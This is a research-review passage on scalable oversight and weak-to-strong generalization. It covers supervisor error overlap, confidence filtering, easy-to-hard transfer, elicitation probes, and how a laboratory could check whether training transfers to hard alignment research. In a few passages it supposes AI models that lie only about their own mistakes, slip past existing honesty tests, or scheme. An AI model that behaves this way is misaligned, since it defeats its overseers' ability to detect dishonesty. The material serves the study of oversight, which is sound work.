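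It also matters whether the supervisor is wrong about the same things as the student. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, measures this as the supervisor's error rate on questions the student gets wrong minus its error rate on questions the student gets right. Suppose a student is wrong about 200 of 1,000 questions, and two supervisors each mislabel 200. If one mislabels 20% of the questions the student gets wrong and 20% of the rest, the difference is zero, and its labels correct 160 of the student's mistakes. If the other mislabels 80% of the questions the student gets wrong and 5% of the rest, the difference is 75 percentage points, and its labels correct only 40. An AI supervisor that makes mostly the same mistakes as the student would therefore correct few of them, even if its overall accuracy looked acceptable.

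One possible remedy is to train the student only on labels the supervisor is confident about. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested this on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, using a 125-million-parameter supervisor and a 1.3-billion-parameter student. The student scored 67.7% when trained on the most confident 30% of the supervisor's labels, 65.9% when trained on all of them, and 64.4% when trained on human labels. Burns and colleagues had found that such filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. The two results are compatible if preference labels are unusually noisy. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) instead proposes retraining the student on the examples the student itself is most confident about. Neither method would help with the long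 reports above if both models were confident that the reports were sound.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why students outperform their supervisors: the student can represent more complex rules, the training discourages it from fitting the labels too closely, or the training stops before the student learns the supervisor's errors. The last two depend on the student copying its supervisor imperfectly, so training it longer on more labels could make it worse.

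### From easy examples to hard ones

If hard examples have unreliable labels, a laboratory can train only on easy ones that people label correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported that easy examples in Llama-2-70b's prompt produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples did. This held for six measures of difficulty.

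Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess. They trained models on puzzles that people find easy, rated below cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, up to a rating of about 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

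Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined the question in finer steps. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 3 only 12% of the time. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped less the further the test level was from the training level, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original.

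They also found that the questions people consider hard often differ from the ones that are hard for models. School grade, for example, was a poor predictor of how well models would do. This is a problem for a laboratory, which has to choose training tasks that people can check. Those tasks may be close in difficulty to the target tasks for people but not for the model, and the gap in difficulty for the model seems to be what limits transfer.

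Transfer also depends on the type of training. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained by imitation had trouble transferring between easy and hard tasks in both directions. But according to Kordi and colleagues' summary of the same work, reward models trained on easy tasks could still generalise to harder ones. So a model may learn to evaluate hard work from easy examples even when it doesn't learn to produce it, which would suit a laboratory that mainly needs better evaluators.

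In all these tests, the hard examples were harder versions of the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared this kind of transfer with transferring the same procedure to a different representation. Nearly all the training methods improved results on larger problems when the models had seen only small ones, but transfer between representations was more difficult. Going from checkable alignment tasks to fuzzy ones may be a bigger change than either, since both the form of the problem and the criterion for a good answer can differ.

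### When something is easier to learn than the truth

Easy examples may also leave it unclear which property a model should learn. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting a model to judge whether statements are true, either by training on easy labelled examples or by using no labels. Its easy-to-hard method trains a probe of the model's internal activity on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

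The probe sometimes transferred well. When given one malicious and one safe sequence of computer commands, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The methods did worse when the data contained a distraction. The researchers gave the models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a sentence stating which answer a professor had given. The professor was right only half the time, so the sentence didn't help identify the correct solution, but the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less. In another test, the researchers asked the models whether political statements were factually correct, and almost every method sorted the statements mainly by whether they were left-wing or right-wing.

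Similarly, a research agent trained on uncontroversial findings might learn to recognise what specialists believe instead of what is true. The two match on nearly every easy example but differ on questions where specialists are wrong.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would have given the political claims scores in the middle, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics problems. Combining easy-to-hard training with label-free methods helped in some tests but not others. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

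A label-free method may have nothing to find if the model has no clear concept of the desired property. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a task designed to be impossible, in which a poem counts as better if it mentions the sun. The model could not have known about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. It isn't clear whether today's models have learned the concept "this experiment would expose a deceptive model".

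### Reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks

Developers already train models by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and other tasks that a program can score. Some people expect that a model trained on enough of these tasks will develop general skills that also work on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for this idea. Its supporters can point out that models write well even though no program can score an essay properly.

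Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, so developers can train on readers' ratings or have models criticise their own drafts. On their account, models write well because they were trained on writing, which doesn't show that skill at mathematics carried over. Developers have no equally reliable ratings for tasks that are hard to supervise.

This weakens the example but doesn't refute the general claim, because the skill could come partly from each source. Developers could separate the two sources by training one model only on tasks that a program can score and another on the same tasks plus ratings of essays. If the first model wrote essays almost as well as the second, that would be evidence of transfer. But it would still be transfer to a task people can judge, and the developers would rely on those judgments to know that it had worked.

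Carlsmith thinks that training on tasks with clear scores could eventually produce general abilities that are good enough for domains people can't evaluate well. He worries that these abilities may emerge only in systems much more powerful than alignment research would otherwise need, and that such systems are more likely to be scheming.

### Knowing whether the transfer worked

Someone has to judge a model's work on a hard task to find out whether training on an easy one has improved it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are already known, when the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

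Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 past results. It trains an agent on 800, and the agent predicts 90% of the remaining 200 correctly. There are at least two ways it could have done this:

- It has learned what leads models to lie.
- It has learned which kinds of test produce low scores, for example that models do worse in long role-plays than on short factual questions.

Suppose some models lie only about their own mistakes, and no existing test covers this. Both agents correctly predict that such a model will pass the existing tests. When asked to design a new test, the agent that understands lying might include a situation in which the model has made a mistake. The other might write another long role-play, which the dishonest model would also pass. The two agents have the same score on the training task, and the laboratory can't tell whose test is better unless it already knows which models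 are dishonest, which it needs the new test to find out reliably.

One possible solution is to understand transfer well enough to predict it. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, checking it on difficulty 2, and using the result to estimate how it will do on difficulty 3, which nobody can check. This could work if the problems at difficulty 3 are of the same kind, only harder. But the experiment never tests the step from problems people can check to problems they can't. The results on neighbouring levels of difficulty also suggest that success at one step is a poor guide to success several steps away.

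A mathematical theory could make the prediction firmer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound from 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Results like this are attractive because a laboratory can measure misfit without an answer key. However, they often assume that the student can represent the true rule, and someone would have to judge whether that holds for a fuzzy research task.

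The other solution is to get better at judging the hard task, for example through debate. Training on the easy task can still be useful in that case. If a panel of experts needs a week to judge one experimental design, a laboratory can't train on thousands of their verdicts, but it could collect 50 and use them to check whether training on the easier task of prediction had carried over to experimental design. This check works only if the panel's verdicts are free of the systematic errors that made the task hard to supervise.

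### Practice tasks with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of tasks that resemble hard-to-supervise research but have known answers. The first is work that only specialists can judge. A laboratory could train an agent on related tasks that non-specialists can check, have it attempt the specialist task, and ask specialists to grade the result. Comparing this agent with one trained directly on specialists' grades would show how much of the possible improvement had carried over from the related tasks.

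Weak-to-strong experiments already have this form, with a small model as the non-specialist and the answer key as the specialist. Some debate experiments have used people, such as the physics debates whose judges knew little physics. But those experiments measured whether debate improved the judges' verdicts, not whether an agent's training transferred.

The other source is finished research that the agent hasn't seen. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a project completed after its training data ends, and compare its conclusions with the project's. More projects would be available for older models, though the findings might not apply to newer ones. The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers in much this way, but the researchers did not train the agents on an easier task first, so it provides no evidence about transfer. Bowkis and colleagues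 propose both sources but report no results from either.

Some tasks have recorded answers even though people are bad at working them out. In one such task, used in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which the man wrote. The paper uses this task because language models are far better at it than people. Such tasks are closer to the situation a laboratory will face with superhuman systems, but guessing an author's gender from a blog post has little in common with deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

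Even a very good result on any of these tasks might not extend to work that no expert can judge. When experts know the answer, they have often written about it, and a model may have read their explanations. Burns and colleagues consider this a serious limitation of their experiments, and they partly addressed it with image models that had never seen a label. A stronger model trained on labels from an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. That is a PGR of about 42%, so transfer doesn't depend entirely on having read the answers. But people had still defined the image categories and could recognise them.

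Finished research has a different bias, because it includes only questions that researchers believe they have settled. A collection from 1880 would have listed the existence of the aether as a correct answer, and an agent would have lost marks for doubting it. More recent collections presumably contain similar errors that nobody can remove yet.

A laboratory would learn more from failures on these tasks than from successes. If training on predictions doesn't produce better experimental designs even where specialists can grade them, there is little reason to rely on it where they can't. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such tests, people may not notice that a method doesn't work until it fails catastrophically.
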